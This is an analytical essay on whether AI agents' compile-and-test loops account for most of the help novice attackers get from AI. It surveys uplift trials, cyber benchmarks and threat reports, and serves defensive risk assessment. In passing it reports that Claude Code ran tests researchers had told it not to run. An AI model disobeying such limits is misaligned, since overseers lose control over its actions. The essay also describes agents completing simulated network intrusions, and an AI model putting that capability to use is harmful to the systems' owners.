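# Do compile-and-test loops give novice attackers most of the help they get from AI?

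## What a compile-and-test loop is and how help to attackers is measured

A compile-and-test loop is the cycle in which a programmer writes code, runs it, reads the error message or wrong output, changes the code, and runs it again. Compiling code translates it into a form the machine can run, and the compiler reports an error where the code breaks the rules of the language. Programmers spend much of their day in this loop, but people who cannot program tend to get stuck at the first error. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do much of this work for them.

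One question for AI security is whether this loop provides most of the practical help that novice attackers, people with little programming or security skill, get when they use AI to attack computer systems. Rival explanations are stronger models, help in getting started, or the attacker's own skill and the weakness of the targets.

The answer affects where safeguards should go. Developers train models to decline harmful requests (refusal training), but a refusal applies to one request. If most of the help arrives over twenty rounds of small repairs, each unremarkable by itself, checks on single answers are poorly suited to catching it. Session monitoring, which evaluates a whole conversation, agent run or account history, would then matter more, and so would limits on code execution such as a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what running code can reach. These measures would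 be less useful if the help came mainly from one good answer. The question is also timely, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had observed a clear increase in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026.

### From a single response to a loop

A language model by itself only produces text, and a single response includes no check on whether the answer works. To act on a computer, the model needs software around it. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) describes the most basic version, in which the software sends the model a prompt, carries out the action the model chooses, returns the result, and repeats.

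Names for this surrounding software vary. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) uses "harness" for the part that runs the loop and "scaffold" for the part that adds tools and memory. Other writers distinguish what a developer assembles beforehand from what happens at runtime, though in practice the two overlap. "Scaffold" can also mean the whole layer of tools, memory and instructions around a model.

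A model in this kind of scaffold is an agent. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) cites a common definition, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". It adds that the term now means the model picks the next action, whereas in older automated workflows a programmer fixed the order in advance. A coding agent is one that has tools to edit files and run programs. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, and OpenAI's Codex are examples.

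The loop depends on execution feedback, which is the error message, test result or program output that comes back when code is compiled or run. *The Art of Repair* (2025) distinguishes this from self-feedback, in which a model comments on its own output without an outside check. Unlike a compiler error, those comments are not necessarily evidence about the code.

Someone who has never programmed might want a script that sorts two thousand holiday photos into a folder for each month. The first version stops immediately with an error because the computer lacks an add-on library that the script needs. Once that is fixed, the script runs to the end, but it puts all the photos that came through a messaging app into a folder for January 1970 because they carry no date.

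With a single response, the user gets only the first version. When no photos move, the user can tell that it failed, but has to find the cause and fix it alone. Searching the web for the error text may be enough. If it isn't, the project ends there and the user never discovers the second fault.

In a human-carried loop, the user runs the script, pastes the error into a chat assistant and gets back an explanation and a corrected version. The model diagnoses and repairs the fault, but the user still has to run the code and notice that something is wrong. Noticing the missing library takes no skill. The misplaced photos are harder because no error message appears. The user must open the folders, see that January 1970 makes no sense, and describe the problem well enough for the model to work on it.

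In an agent-run loop, the model runs the script, reads the error, installs the library and tries again, so it does all the noticing, diagnosing and fixing. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives a similar harmless example, in which an agent asked to fix failing tests may run the tests, read the errors, find and edit the relevant files, then run the tests again. The second photo fault shows that the loop catches only the mistakes its test can detect. If the agent counts the pictures in each folder, it can catch the mistake. If it checks only that the script finished, it will report success, and the user will find the odd folder weeks later.

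The two kinds of loop also occur together in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes every prompt as the start of a manual loop that the user directs and in which the agent runs its own cycle of acting and checking.

Code suits such loops unusually well. Reid and colleagues argue that software is something of an exception among the uses of agents because a program can check the output and errors surface quickly, whereas in law, for example, a qualified person has to assess the result. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) tested four models in two programming languages on the 32 harmless programming problems that models had failed most often, giving them their error messages and failed tests to work from. All four beat their own single-attempt success rates by a good margin. DeepSeek-R1 and a small OpenAI reasoning model improved steadily from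 round to round, and the other two gained less.

Comparing a loop with a single attempt doesn't separate the benefit of feedback from that of extra tries, which raise the chance of success even when nobody reads the error. Some models also used the feedback better than others, so the benefit of a loop depends partly on the model.

### The attacker's own machine and someone else's system

An attacker can use a development loop, which builds and tests a program on their own machine, or a live-operation loop, which acts on someone else's system and responds to what happens there.

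The photo script belongs to the first setting, where failure does almost no harm. The user can copy the photos beforehand, run the script fifty times and start over after each mistake, and the error messages are complete. On someone else's system, the feedback may be partial or misleading, a failed attempt can alert the defender, and the attacker often cannot restore the starting conditions. In the NCSC's account of recent attacks, as Martin relates it, the agents work faster than human attackers without such tools, search exhaustively, learn at once from failures and cost little to run. They are also noisy, which for now makes them easy to detect.

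So evidence that AI can get a program working on the attacker's own machine does not establish that it can complete an intrusion, and a model may be good at operating inside a network for reasons other than skill at repairing code. Much of the experimental evidence comes from capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), which fall between getting a program working and carrying out a live intrusion. In these security exercises, the solver proves success by retrieving a hidden string from a practice system. The solver acts on a separate machine and reacts to its responses, as in a live operation, but usually nobody is defending that machine. For this reason, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, calls for future tests to include active defenders.

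### Uplift, and what to subtract

Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with AI than with the other resources that person would have had. For success rates it is a subtraction:

uplift = success rate with AI − success rate without it

The second term causes most of the difficulty, because studies differ widely in what the comparison group can use. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running such studies. Some studies allowed basic internet search, others human experts or alternative software. The paper also distinguishes two terms that people often conflate. A control group is the set of participants without AI in one study, and a baseline is the reference point for comparing results across studies or over time. It also points out that the word "uplift" implies AI access helps, though some studies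 find no improvement. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a primary term, partly because it doesn't specify what a study estimates.

Three baselines recur in work on cyberattacks. The most common is access to the internet without AI. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues compared novices who had AI-generated code with novices who had only the internet. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) used a similar baseline, a world with little or no AI use, which they reconstructed from threat intelligence, past cases and expert review.

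The second baseline is earlier AI. Sperisen and colleagues compared a coding agent from April 2026 with what people had managed using the chatbots of 2025. This comparison measures recent change, which is often what a developer deciding on a release wants to know. But if the baseline moves forward with each generation, the comparison can hide the total increase in help, because ten modest increases may add up to a very large one.

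The third baseline is the stock of ready-made criminal tools. "Script kiddie" is old slang for an attacker who runs programs that others wrote, and such people did damage long before chatbots. NCSC's *Annual Review 2024* (2024) warned that the spread of advanced intrusion tools was lowering the barrier to entry for criminals and states. AI can look less impressive against this baseline. In November 2026 the NCSC noted that attackers' AI agents were using tools that offered nothing a typical attacker could not already get. It saw the advantage in speed, persistence and cost.

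The distinction between such tools and AI may also blur soon. Schneier (2026), in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, expects people to share small models as they once shared script-kiddie tools. Open-weight models make this possible because anyone can download their parameters and run them without the developer's supervision.

Uplift also comes in several kinds, and they need not move together:

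- **Success** is the share of people or attempts that reach the goal.
- **Speed** is the time they take. In a randomised trial that RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, found that novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, a difference that was not statistically significant. Figures of this sort cover only the people who finished, and AI may change who finishes.
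- **Scale** is how many attacks one person can launch, or how many people can launch them. A trial that hands each participant one task cannot measure it. Murray and colleagues estimate it with models under the name "volume uplift", and add "target uplift", the ability to go after larger and better defended victims. Their figures come from the judgement of experts and of language models simulating experts, so they are forecasts of a kind and not observations.
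- **Depth** is how far a person gets through a task with several steps. The novices with AI-generated code in the study by Che and colleagues got nearly one step further on average. A person can gain a step and still fail.

Success and speed gave different results in one contest, a benchmark from the security-training company Hack The Box. IT Brief New Zealand reported that AI sometimes helped weaker teams solve more challenges, but that lower-performing teams with AI were 12.5% slower than comparable human-only teams. The slower teams often got caught in unproductive loops, which the company attributed to limited oversight and little fluency with the tools.

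### Who counts as a novice

Studies use the word "novice" for people with very different levels of skill. Che and colleagues have low-skill opportunists in mind and tested 38 novices. Aguirre and colleagues divided 157 participants between AI and control groups and compared novices with technically trained people. At the most skilled end, *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed a single "novice" who was a skilled IT professional new to CTFs. That person could presumably already read an error message, which is the skill at issue here.

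Other work grades skill on a scale. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* sorts tasks by the experience they typically require, from under a year for an apprentice to ten years or more for an expert. Murray and colleagues use five levels of attacker, from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable institutions. Because AISI's scale rates tasks while Murray and colleagues' rates attackers and their resources, a low rating on one is not equivalent to a low rating on the other.

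Threat reports use the term even more loosely. In May 2025, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* grouped novice criminals with hackers for hire and hacktivists as people whom AI tools would uplift "from a low base". Nobody had tested these people's skills. They have a motive to attack, which study participants lack, and they can keep trying for months. Paskov and colleagues note that researchers cannot recruit real attackers and must use students or professionals, whose incentives differ. One of their interviewees added that a complete newcomer to AI might show little uplift today but a lot after six months of practice. A short trial could therefore understate how much AI would help a determined beginner.

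### Two forms of the claim

The weak form of the claim is that the loop helps novices. Testing it requires two groups of novices using the same model, with one group limited to single responses and the other allowed to run code and return the results to the model. If the second group does better, the weak form holds for that model and task.

The strong form is that the loop gives novices *most* of the help they get from AI. This needs a third group without AI, because "most" is a share of a total, and the total is the distance from the baseline to the loop. Some invented success rates make the difference plain:

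| | Internet only | Single response | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 20% | 25% | 30% |
| Stronger model | 20% | 40% | 80% |

The loop helps in both rows. With the stronger model, AI adds 60 percentage points, 20 from the single response and 40 from the loop, so the strong form is true. With the weaker model, the single response and the loop add 5 points each, so the strong form is false.

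Suppose that a novice moves from single responses by the weaker model to a loop with the stronger one, and gains 55 points. The loop accounts for only 5 of those points if it is added before the switch in models, but 40 if it is added after. Neither order is the correct one, so when the loop and the model each make the other more useful, there is no single way to divide the gain between them unless one is held fixed.

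Real comparisons seldom isolate the effect of the loop. In the trial by Aguirre and colleagues, people with AI could ask follow-up questions, so their results combine the effects of single responses and any loops they ran by hand. Sperisen and colleagues later tried the same challenges with a coding agent that ran the loop, but they also used a newer model and took the participants' place.

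## The case that the loop gives novices most of their help

Experts and novices both write code that fails, but experts can work out which of several possible causes produced an error and fix it, while novices get stuck. If this skill is the experts' main advantage, a loop in which an AI agent tests the code and fixes the errors gives novices what they most lack. They can benefit without understanding the fault or even knowing there was one. Threat reports describe attackers roughly like this, who could not debug their own programs without AI.

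Two hundred lines of nearly correct code are of little use to someone who cannot find the one wrong line, so a better single response helps that person only if it needs no repair. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) makes a similar point about ordinary programming, noting that most evaluations score a single attempt but "real-world value concentrates in the iterative loop".

### Why retries matter more in longer projects

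Small pieces of code often work the first time. Whole projects seldom do, because one broken piece can stop everything. Suppose a project has k steps that must all work, and the model gets each step right with probability p at the first try. With one try per step, the chance of finishing is

p^k

Now let the model check each step and try again if it failed, up to n tries in all. A step then fails only if all n tries fail, which has probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of finishing is

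(1 − (1 − p)^n)^k

If a project has six steps and a model has a 70% chance of getting each one right on each try, it will finish the project about 12% of the time with one try per step. With three tries per step, it will complete each step 97.3% of the time and the whole project about 85% of the time, without being any better at writing code.

On these numbers, the strong form of the claim holds easily. The loop adds 73 percentage points. A single response adds at most 12, even if novices with only the internet never finish, so the loop provides at least 86% of the help. This comparison slightly understates the help from a single response, since a novice who gets a broken answer can still search the web for the error message. If novices repair 40% of the faults that way, their success rate with single responses rises from 12% to 30%. The loop then adds 55 points, still at least 64% of the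 total.

If a stronger model gets 95% of steps right on the first try, it would finish the six-step project 74% of the time with one try per step, and the loop can add only 26 points. But people tend to give stronger models bigger jobs. In a 40-step project, the same model would finish 13% of the time with one try per step and more than 99% of the time with three. So better models reduce the loop's share of the help if people keep attempting the same projects, but may not if they attempt longer ones.

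The formula rests on three assumptions: the tries are independent, every failure is visible, and failing costs nothing. None of them is quite true.

Tries are not independent, because a model that misunderstands a step once will often misunderstand it again. In the extreme case, some steps are beyond the model however often it tries. If 10% of steps are like this, the chance that all six are within reach is 0.9^6, or about 53%, and retries cannot raise the success rate above that. If the model still gets 70% of all steps right on the first try, allowing three tries per step already brings the chance of completing all six to about 50%.

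The other two assumptions fail, and both failures affect the arithmetic in the same way. On a live target, a failed try may alert the defender and end the operation. On the attacker's own machine, a fault may produce no error, so the loop continues with a broken step. Suppose one failed try in five ruins the project for one of these reasons. With three tries, the attacker then completes the project 56% of the time.

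| Six steps, 70% right at the first try | One try per step | Up to three tries |
|---|---|---|
| All three assumptions hold | 12% | 85% |
| 10% of steps are beyond the model | 12% | 50% |
| One failed try in five is fatal | 12% | 56% |
| Both problems at once | 12% | 37% |

Even in the last row, retries triple the success rate, so the argument can hold without ideal conditions, but only if the first-try success rate is low enough to leave room for repair and the model can see and fix its failures. Most of the evidence on how often real tasks meet those conditions comes from harmless programming.

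### How much real models gain from retrying

In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave seven models short Python problems and, when a solution failed, returned the error message and asked for a correction, up to four times. Every model improved, by 4.9 to 17.1 percentage points on HumanEval, a standard set of 164 problems, and by 16 to 30 points on MBPP, a set of 257 basic problems where first attempts failed more often. The first repair helped most, and the first two rounds produced at least three quarters of the gain.

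These results also show that real retries help much less than independent ones would. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, solved 67% of the HumanEval problems on its first try. Five independent tries at that rate would solve 99.6%, but the model reached only 77% with retries, leaving 38 problems unsolved. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model, repaired 73% of its initial failures, compared with 30% for Llama. On 50 harder competition problems, none of the four models that Arimbur tested solved more than 16%, even with repairs.

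The kind of error mattered too. The models fixed about 77% of errors in which the code referred to something undefined, where the error message more or less identifies the fault, but only about 45% of errors in which the code ran and gave the wrong output. The photo-sorting script had one error of each kind.

Arimbur then compared repair with asking for five fresh solutions and never showing the model an error. For four models on HumanEval, this worked nearly as well. Llama 3.3 70B solved 93.3% with repair and 90.9% with fresh attempts, and the smallest model did slightly better with fresh attempts. The comparison isn't exact, because the fresh attempts also used a setting that makes a model's answers more varied. Still, much of the benefit on short problems seems to come from having several tries and knowing which one worked, and less from the text of the error. Somebody still has to run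 all five solutions and recognise the good one, and a novice might want to hand that job over.

Larger tasks leave more room for repair. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Go Beyond Coding?*, collected 268 real software packages that compile for one type of processor but not for another. For 163 of these, they compared a single attempt, in which the model saw only the error log and basic information about the package, with a loop of up to three rounds, in which it could inspect and edit files and rebuild the package. GPT-5 fixed 6% in the single attempt and 63% in the loop.

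A jump from 6% to 63% is about what we would expect if the strong form of the claim were true, but feedback does not explain all of it. In the single attempt, the model also had no tools for reading files, and a model that can't open the relevant file may fail for that reason alone. Within the loop, GPT-5's success rate rose from 37% after the first round to 63% after the third. This 26-point gain is a better measure of the value of further rounds, but it probably understates the value of feedback as a whole, because a model could rebuild the package several times within a round.

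Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same tools and the same three rounds, but went only from 6% in the single attempt to 10% in the loop. It gained nothing after the first round. Zhao and colleagues found that it typically edited files only in that round and then resubmitted the package unchanged. The same loop added 57 points for GPT-5 and 4 for Claude, so it would be misleading to credit GPT-5's result to the loop alone.

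*Reproduction Test Generation for Java SWE Issues* (2026) offers a cleaner test, cutting the loop short while keeping everything else in a system that writes tests to reproduce reported bugs. When the system stopped after its first round of execution feedback, successes fell from 100 to 85 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 99 to 84 with GPT-5.2. The system also keeps a record of earlier changes so that the model doesn't repeat its mistakes, and removing that record reduced successes by 12% and 9%, respectively. The later rounds were useful, but most of the successes did not depend on them.

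### When running the code makes little difference

*To Run or Not to Run* (2026) provides the main evidence against the view. Lin, Zhu and colleagues varied only each agent's access to code execution, across 3,000 attempts to repair 200 bugs. The bugs came from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from problems reported in open-source projects.

| Bugs fixed | Without running project code | With unlimited running |
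|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, first set of 100 | 63% | 64% |
| Claude Code, second set of 100 | 64% | 67% |
| Codex, first set of 100 | 74% | 73% |
| Codex, second set of 100 | 73% | 75% |

The average difference is 1.25 points and not statistically significant. Claude Code sometimes ran tests although the researchers had told it not to, so they repeated one set with the test commands blocked. Claude Code then fixed 63% of the bugs, compared with 67% when it had full access. With only 100 bugs in each set, the study could have missed a real benefit of a few points, but not one as large as the one in the six-step example. Execution also didn't help more with complicated bugs, where one would expect it to matter most.

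Part of the explanation is that in more than half of the cases the agents made one edit and stopped, whether or not they could run the code. The rest is that the agents' own tests often missed bad fixes. Lin and colleagues looked at bugs that an agent failed to fix both with and without execution. Where the agent had tested its fix, its own tests had passed at least once in 81% of Claude Code's failures and in all of Codex's, so it had no visible failure to respond to. The official tests, which the agents could not see, then rejected the fix.

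Differences in where the feedback comes from help to reconcile the studies. In Arimbur's experiment, the errors came from the benchmark's own tests, so the feedback after each try showed whether the code met the official standard. In the work on software packages, the goal was a successful build, and the build service reported whether the build had succeeded. In SWE-bench, the agent has to write its own check, which may be wrong in the same way as the code. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* describes this problem with tests that models write for themselves. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (2026) cites critical surveys which found that the benefit of self-correction depends heavily on the source of the feedback, and that unclear experimental protocols can exaggerate the benefit.

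A loop should therefore help most when the available check matches what the user wants. An agent can check on the user's machine whether a program starts, but not whether it will do what the user wants on a computer the user has never seen, which is often what matters to an attacker.

The bug-fixing result also has limits as evidence about novices. The agents started from working projects and written bug reports, and a ready-made environment ran the official tests. They never had to get the software running, which is where many beginners give up. The agents without execution could still read files and revise their work over many turns, so the experiment measured the value of running code inside an agent, not the difference between an agent and a single answer. Lin and colleagues add that execution may matter more for other tasks, such as finding security flaws that appear only when a program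 runs.

Some failures happen because the model lacks information that no error message supplies. *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior* (2026) tested models on adding error-handling code to existing software. After four rounds of repair, models with a basic prompt succeeded on 84% of tasks, counting a task as solved if any of five attempts worked. Models that also received relevant context from the rest of the software succeeded on 96%. Without that context, extra rounds helped less and less. Tasks that fail for lack of context are a realistic version of the steps the model can't do in the arithmetic above, except that the model could do them if the user knew what context to supply, which an expert is more likely to know than a novice.

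All of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and current models are considerably stronger. They probably get more right on the first try, which would reduce the loop's share of the help, but they probably also make better use of errors, which would increase it.

### How much the user still has to understand

The argument also assumes that a user can leave the diagnosis to the agent and still get a working result. Records of everyday use give some reason to doubt this. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from open-source developers. The developers interrupted the agent, corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure in about half of all turns. They kept only 59% of the agents' code in the versions they saved.

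If agents need this much correction, a person who can't supply it should do worse. However, the sessions came from developers who had chosen to share their records, and the most common type of user was an expert with exacting demands. A developer may reject working code because it is hard to maintain, which matters less to someone who needs a program to work only once. Some of the corrections also take no skill, such as reporting that a button does nothing. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote practically all of the code that the developer kept, but Baumann and colleagues did not measure how well novices do when they work this way.

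In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) used a quiz to measure how much 54 computer science students knew about web programming, then asked them to build a website for a variant of noughts and crosses. Half had an agent that edited their files, and the other half had a chatbot that gave only short, generic help with syntax.

Students who knew more wrote more accurate code with the chatbot, but prior skill made no detectable difference with the agent, as we would expect if the loop gives novices most of their help. However, students who used the agent understood their code less well, and this loss was greater among novices. When asked which of two versions of a piece of code was theirs, students who had used the agent chose correctly 59% of the time, close to guessing, compared with 96% for the chatbot group.

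The students then had to add features without the agent. Those who had used it started from better code but understood it less. These effects roughly cancelled out, and the agent group did not extend their websites significantly more accurately than the chatbot group (p = 0.712). A novice who finishes a task this way has to go back to the agent for every change, including later repairs.

The study is weaker evidence for the loop than it first appears. The agent edited files, but Balepur and colleagues do not describe it as running code or reading errors. The students could have completed the loop themselves by previewing the website and reporting problems, but only 4% of their prompts did this, while 79% copied the task's requirements. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from good first answers to a clearly specified task. The chatbot used for comparison was also deliberately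 weak, because the researchers had instructed it to refuse to debug. The students were novices only in a relative sense, with more than five years of coding experience on average.

### Laboratory work, where people carry the feedback

If the loop gives novices most of their help, AI should help them less in work where no program can run the test and read the result, such as laboratory biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on a series of laboratory tasks related to virology over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. One group had only the internet, and the other also had the leading language models of the time, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

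Of the 77 people with language models, 4 (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 (6.6%) of the 76 with only the internet. The difference is not significant, and the models seem to have helped somewhat on other measures. The group with models was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and a later pooled analysis of the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

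Participants could attempt each task as often as they liked, but each retry took laboratory time, and the person had to carry out the procedure, notice that something had gone wrong and describe it to the model. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not have known enough to recognise a wrong answer or ask a useful follow-up question. About 40% of the group with language models never uploaded an image, though a photograph is one of the few ways to show a chatbot what is happening on a bench. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that they also needed to see how the hands-on work is done.

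The contrast with programming is only suggestive evidence for the loop. The trial compared people with and without language models, and nobody had an automated loop, so it can't show that the missing loop caused the poor result. Laboratory work differs from programming in many other ways, such as requiring manual skill and producing results slowly. The models of mid-2025 also made outright errors on one of the tasks, which better feedback might not have fixed. So few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success. The participants with models got further through the early steps but didn't finish more often, which could also mean that AI mainly helps novices to get started.

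## The case that the help comes from elsewhere

There are three main alternatives to the view that compile-and-test loops give novice attackers most of the help they get from AI. One is that AI mainly helps novices get started. Another is that the help comes from the strength of the model, and the third is that code was never what held novice attackers back.

### Help in getting started

Someone who wants to attack a computer system but knows nothing about computers faces problems before writing any code. They don't know the names for the parts of the task, so they can't search for them. They can't tell which tutorials are relevant, and they may give up on the first evening because they see no progress. A chat assistant can deal with much of this in one answer by giving them an outline, some vocabulary and enough confidence to continue. Researchers at RAND call this kind of help onboarding.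 On this view, the later rounds of fixing code matter less, because a person who knows the right words can use the same manuals and forums as everyone else.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, tested how much a chat assistant can help on its own. They wrote 100 technical questions of the sort an attacker might ask partway through a task. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered just over half of them correctly, and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered a third. They concluded that such help lets people learn known techniques faster and makes it moderately easier to get started, but does not let a complete novice carry out a whole attack. Current models would answer many more of the questions correctly, but a user would still need some technical knowledge to know what to ask.

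It is also unclear how much newcomers need AI to teach them. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels, covering over 15 years. They think people overstate AI's role as a hacking instructor, because newcomers value the company and sense of belonging as much as the knowledge. If so, the criminal underground already onboarded newcomers, and the uplift from AI is only what it adds to that.

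Defenders of the loop can reply that a newcomer with an excellent outline will still run into an error message an hour later. Orientation is also what the internet supplies best, through free courses and videos, so AI may add little to it, whereas few strangers will repair someone's program twenty times in an evening. The security-testing company Irregular writes in *CyScenarioBench* that non-experts increasingly rely on models for planning, troubleshooting and orchestration (coordinating many steps into one operation). Planning fits the onboarding view and troubleshooting fits the loop, but Irregular gives no figures for how the help divides between them.

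Both sides could be right about the same person. Suppose 30% of novices would make a serious first attempt on their own, and 90% would if a chat assistant encouraged them. Suppose also that the attempt is the six-step project from the retry formula, with a 70% chance of success on each try.

| Share of novices who finish | One try per step | Up to three tries |
|---|---|---|
| Without onboarding | 4% | 25% |
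| With onboarding | 11% | 76% |

Onboarding adds 7 points without the loop and 51 with it. These numbers are invented, but onboarding helps more with the loop than without it whenever a person must both start and finish. To find out which obstacle is larger in practice, researchers could record where novices without AI stop. If most of them never write a line of code, onboarding matters more than it would if most of them gave up at an error.

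### The strength of the model

The second rival view is that the help comes from the strength of the model, and the loop is only a way to use it. The retry formula gives this some support, because with no retries, raising the chance of getting each step right from 0.7 to 0.95 raises the chance of completing the six-step project from about 12% to about 74%.

Three tries per step would do even more for the weaker model, but only if it didn't repeat its mistakes. A more realistic version of the formula uses the repair rates that Arimbur measured, 30% for the small Llama model and 73% for the stronger Gemini model. If a model gets a step right at first with probability p and eventually repairs a share r of the steps it got wrong, its chance of finishing k steps is

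(p + (1 − p)r)^k

The table applies the two measured repair rates to the two imaginary models.

| | Six steps, no repair | Six steps, with repair | 40 steps, no repair | 40 steps, with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model (p = 0.70, r = 0.30) | 12% | 24% | about 0% | about 0% |
| Stronger model (p = 0.95, r = 0.73) | 74% | 92% | 13% | 58% |

On the short project, the stronger model without a loop easily beats the weaker model with one. On the long project, the loop doesn't help the weaker model, but it accounts for most of the stronger model's success. So how much the loop matters depends on how long the project is and whether the model is good enough to benefit.

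Cybersecurity tests also show large gains from better models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length of task that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. Each model gets the same simple scaffold and the same budget of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), so the set-up stays roughly constant while the models change. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 could handle tasks of about 16 minutes. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, beat the trend by a wide margin. Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks, each of which would take an expert more than eight hours, on every attempt.

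AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security than earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt, even with a loop, while the two newer models succeeded in every run they completed. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports 11 such runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The median successful run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. However, AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

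Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on three sets of tests.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges on real software and hardware, solved out of 226 | 34 | 86 |
| Multi-stage scenarios, average success | 27% | 59% |
| Isolated tasks: attacking a simulated network | 94% | 100% |
| Isolated tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Isolated tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |

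The newer model gained 6 to 15 points on isolated tasks other than evasion, and 32 points on the scenarios that string many steps together. The retry formula predicts this, because small improvements at each step multiply. The comparison is loose, though, since GPT-5.6 Sol had little room to improve on most of the isolated tasks.

One objection is that none of these tests removed the loop. A single response could hardly contain a whole attack on a network, because it would have to predict how every machine reacts. The results show that a better model gets more out of a loop, but not how well the same model would do without one.

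AISI has some evidence on how the same model performs with a larger budget. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time within the usual budget, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. On a simulated attack with 32 steps, models kept making progress as AISI raised the budget, in some cases to 100 million tokens, and recent models gained disproportionately. A bigger budget allows longer reasoning as well as more rounds of trial and error, so these results don't isolate the loop's effect, but they do suggest that stronger models benefit more from it.

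The new models may also be stronger partly because they are better at using the loop. In the Zero Energy test, according to Constantin, they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations. If a model's strength includes its ability to learn from a failed attempt, the help credited to the model and the help credited to the loop partly overlap.

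### Whether code is the bottleneck

The last view is that novices could have working code and still fail, because an attacker also has to choose a target worth attacking, avoid detection and turn access into money. Criminals can also already buy tools that work.

According to Hughes and colleagues, people in that market first sold tools that were hard to use, which created a second trade in helping customers set them up and run them. Sellers then found it more profitable to sell the tool and the help together as a service. A customer of such a service may never see an error message. AI that repairs code therefore replaces something a novice with a little money could already get.

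The forum evidence from Hughes and colleagues fits poorly with the loop view. People with little skill found AI coding tools of little use compared with ready-made scripts. AI was replacing older ways of checking errors and copying code, which are part of the loop, but mostly for people who were already skilled. Hughes and colleagues regard coding as a fairly marginal skill in the criminal economy, and say that the dull work of administration, managing customers and collecting money limits growth more than coding does. They found the most disruption from AI in areas such as running bots, writing approach emails and social fraud.

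Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue more generally that testing what a model can do covers only part of a risk assessment, which normally identifies a hazard and estimates how often it will occur and what the consequences will be. Such a test identifies the hazard and helps estimate its frequency. But how often attackers will use an ability also depends on whether it saves them money, lets them reach more victims, requires little skill and gets past defences. The consequences depend on who adopts the ability, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and whether it brings in people who could not have attacked before.

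The main example is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money. Language models write such messages well and cheaply, but writing them was probably not what limited the number of attacks. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing from 2022 to 2023, although ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. An industry group that counts phishing attacks saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free web domains.

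Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that this example does not settle the matter. Criminals may have adopted the technology slowly. Fluent emails may also be the wrong thing to measure, because some scammers appear to write implausible ones on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also consider the objection that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will become dangerous, so broad testing is useful as an early warning. They answer that researchers have limited time and must set priorities somehow.

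Events in 2026 give the objection more weight. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been issuing security patches at record rates since June, without a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the NCSC announced the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. Models had been able to do more than attackers were using them for, but such a gap can close quickly.

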